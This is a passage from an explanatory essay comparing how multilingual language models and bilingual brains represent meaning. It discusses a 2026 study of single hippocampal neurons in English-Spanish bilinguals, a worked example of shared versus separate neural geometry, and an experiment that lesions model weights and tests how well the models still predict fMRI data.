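A diagonal damage matrix is a set of double dissociations between languages. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest effects, such as the collapse of Mistral-7B's Chinese, because the experimenters choose the neurons before they measure the damage. Plaut's result is more relevant, since two languages can depend on different components to different degrees without having separate systems for meaning. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to infer a system's structure, so each case has to be judged alongside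 other evidence.

### Selectivity inside the hub

Different parts of the hub may partly specialise in different modalities. In a variant of the hub-and-spoke model, also by Plaut, hub units close to a spoke contribute to every task, but more to tasks that use that spoke's modality. Brain recordings show a similar gradient. The centre of the hub responds strongly to meaning in any modality, while areas nearer the middle of the brain respond more to pictures and areas higher up respond more to speech and other sounds.

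If language models have a graded hub like this, some middle-layer neurons could be moderately selective for one language and still process meaning for all languages. Calling such neurons "language-specific" would overstate how separately the model processes each language.

### Single neurons in four bilingual people

The evidence from semantic dementia mostly concerns different modalities. A 2026 study in the journal *Cell* provides evidence about different languages. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine, Rice University and Sungkyunkwan University recorded single neurons in four people with epilepsy who had spoken both English and Spanish since the age of about four or five. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe best known for its role in memory.

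Dolan (2026) reports in *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* that all four participants listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts in the two languages. Two of them also read 99 matched phrases aloud and had conversations of 32 to 99 minutes with native speakers. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons in total.

*The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026), by the study's first author, reports that only a handful of neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". The majority responded most strongly to quite different meanings in the two languages. The researchers then represented each word as a point in space, based on the activity of all the neurons together. If two English words were close together, their Spanish translations usually were too. According to Baylor College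 of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, this was still true after the researchers left out the few neurons that responded similarly in both languages.

*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the preprint of the study, reports that English and Spanish use the same neurons along different "readout axes". Yan adds that nearly the same neurons contribute to both languages, and to nearly the same degree. The results could easily be mistaken for evidence of separate neurons, especially because Baylor's announcement compares the two languages to a song played in two musical keys, which requires different piano keys.

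Most of these neurons are therefore not language-selective in LAPE's sense, because they fire about equally often in each language, though for different words. For example, a neuron could respond to "dog" in English and "galaxia" in Spanish and be equally active in both languages overall.

### The same geometry in different coordinates

Two languages can have the same geometry whether they use the same neurons or different ones, as a small example shows. The numbers are made up and show how far each neuron's firing rate is above or below its average.

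| Word | Two shared neurons | Two neurons for each language |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| cat | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| galaxy | (−5, −3) | (−5, −3, 0, 0) |
| perro (dog) | (−1, 3) | (0, 0, 3, 1) |
| gato (cat) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 2) |
| galaxia (galaxy) | (3, −5) | (0, 0, −5, −3) |

In both columns, "dog" is 1.4 units from "cat" and 8.9 units from "galaxy", and the corresponding Spanish words are the same distances apart. With shared neurons, the Spanish pattern is the English one rotated by 90 degrees. The first neuron fires more than usual for "dog" and less than usual for "perro", even though it helps represent both languages.

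With separate neurons, ablating the first two would erase all the English words and leave the Spanish ones intact, whereas ablating either shared neuron would damage both languages. Matching distances therefore don't show whether two languages share a mechanism. The hippocampal recordings support shared neurons, but the researchers did not switch any off, so the study doesn't show whether either language depends on them.

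Neither arrangement would pass the similarity test of Wu and colleagues, which compares vectors without rotating them first. With shared neurons, the cosine similarity between "dog" and "perro" is 0, and between "dog" and "galaxia" it is 0.22. With separate neurons, every English word has a similarity of 0 with every Spanish word. Their test therefore requires more than matching geometry. A later component that recognised animals from the English pattern would misclassify the Spanish pattern unless it rotated that pattern first or used different weights for each language.

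There is some evidence of a consistent rotation in the hippocampus. Dolan reports that the researchers could rotate the responses to English words to predict the response to a held-out Spanish word. If one rotation works for new words, the two languages must arrange meanings similarly. But systems with no components in common can also arrange meanings similarly, like the separately trained models in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*.

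The preprint also reports a shared geometry with different readout axes in multilingual BERT. Languages must share more than this in the models Wu and colleagues tested, because translations were more similar than unrelated sentences even without any rotation. Their claim of a semantic hub in language models is in this respect stronger than the *Cell* study's claim about the hippocampus.

Some brain-imaging studies come closer to Wu and colleagues' test. *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* reviews studies that trained classifiers to recognise a word's meaning from brain activity in one language and then tested them in another. In a listening task, the classifiers worked across languages in several regions, including the left anterior temporal lobe, where the hub-and-spoke model places the hub. A classifier can transfer in this way only if the two languages' activity patterns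 partly match without a rotation. However, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) combines the activity of many neurons at each point, so the overall patterns could match even if single neurons behave differently.

The *Cell* study has other limits. English and Spanish are related, and people who learn a second language later may represent it differently. One of the four participants was under general anaesthesia after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe. *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI to study people who read stories in English and Chinese, which are less closely related. It found that the two languages largely share representations of meaning, but that each changes them in small, systematic ways.

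Even the areas where the brain processes input in each language can overlap. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* finds that bilingual people's knowledge of English and Spanish speech sounds is in the same region, and sometimes in the same groups of neurons.

### Damaged language models and brain scans

Researchers can damage a language model and test whether it still predicts human brain activity. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) did this with six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The brain data came from fMRI scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes, each only in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French).

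To decide what to remove, the researchers trained each model further on novels in each language. They removed parameters, the individual weights that make up a model, instead of whole neurons. For each weight and language, they calculated

importance = |weight| × sum of |gradient| over the training steps

where the gradient measures how much the loss changes when the weight changes. They added a weight's importance in the three languages and defined the top 1% as the shared core. For the language-specific sets, they ranked the weights in each language from 0 to 1, then subtracted the higher of a weight's ranks in the other two languages. For example, a weight ranked 0.98 in French, 0.60 in English and 0.40 in Chinese would score 0.38 for French. They took the top 1% for each language and set one group of weights to zero at a time.

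They then used the vectors from the model's last layer to predict activity at each point in the brain. They fitted a linear model to eight of the nine parts of the story, predicted the responses to the remaining part, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Removing the core lowered the average correlation across the whole brain by 60.32%. Removing the weights specific to one language had a smaller effect. In a Mistral model, this effect was largest for native speakers of that language. Removing the English or French weights also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers.

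The researchers conclude that a shared core with some language-specific specialisation supports the match between models and brains. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it is hard to interpret because the damage to the core was so severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, the damage raised perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, whereas giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of only about 150,000. A model this badly damaged would probably predict brain activity poorly regardless of what the lost weights did.

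The researchers acknowledge this problem. Removing random weights harmed the brain predictions much less, but a better control would remove other weights until the model predicted text equally badly. They suggest this control, and also suggest removing different proportions of the core to see how the effect grows.

The core may not be entirely shared. The score adds up a weight's importance across languages, so a weight that scores 10 in Chinese and 0 in the others ranks above one that scores 3 in all three. Removing the core also made the clusters of English, Chinese and French vectors largely merge, so some of its weights evidently helped keep the languages apart.

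This experiment used only the last layer, so some of the language-specific effects may come from output spokes. Using the middle layers of the same damaged models would test the hub more directly. Scans of bilingual people hearing the story in both languages would show whether the same pattern holds within one brain.
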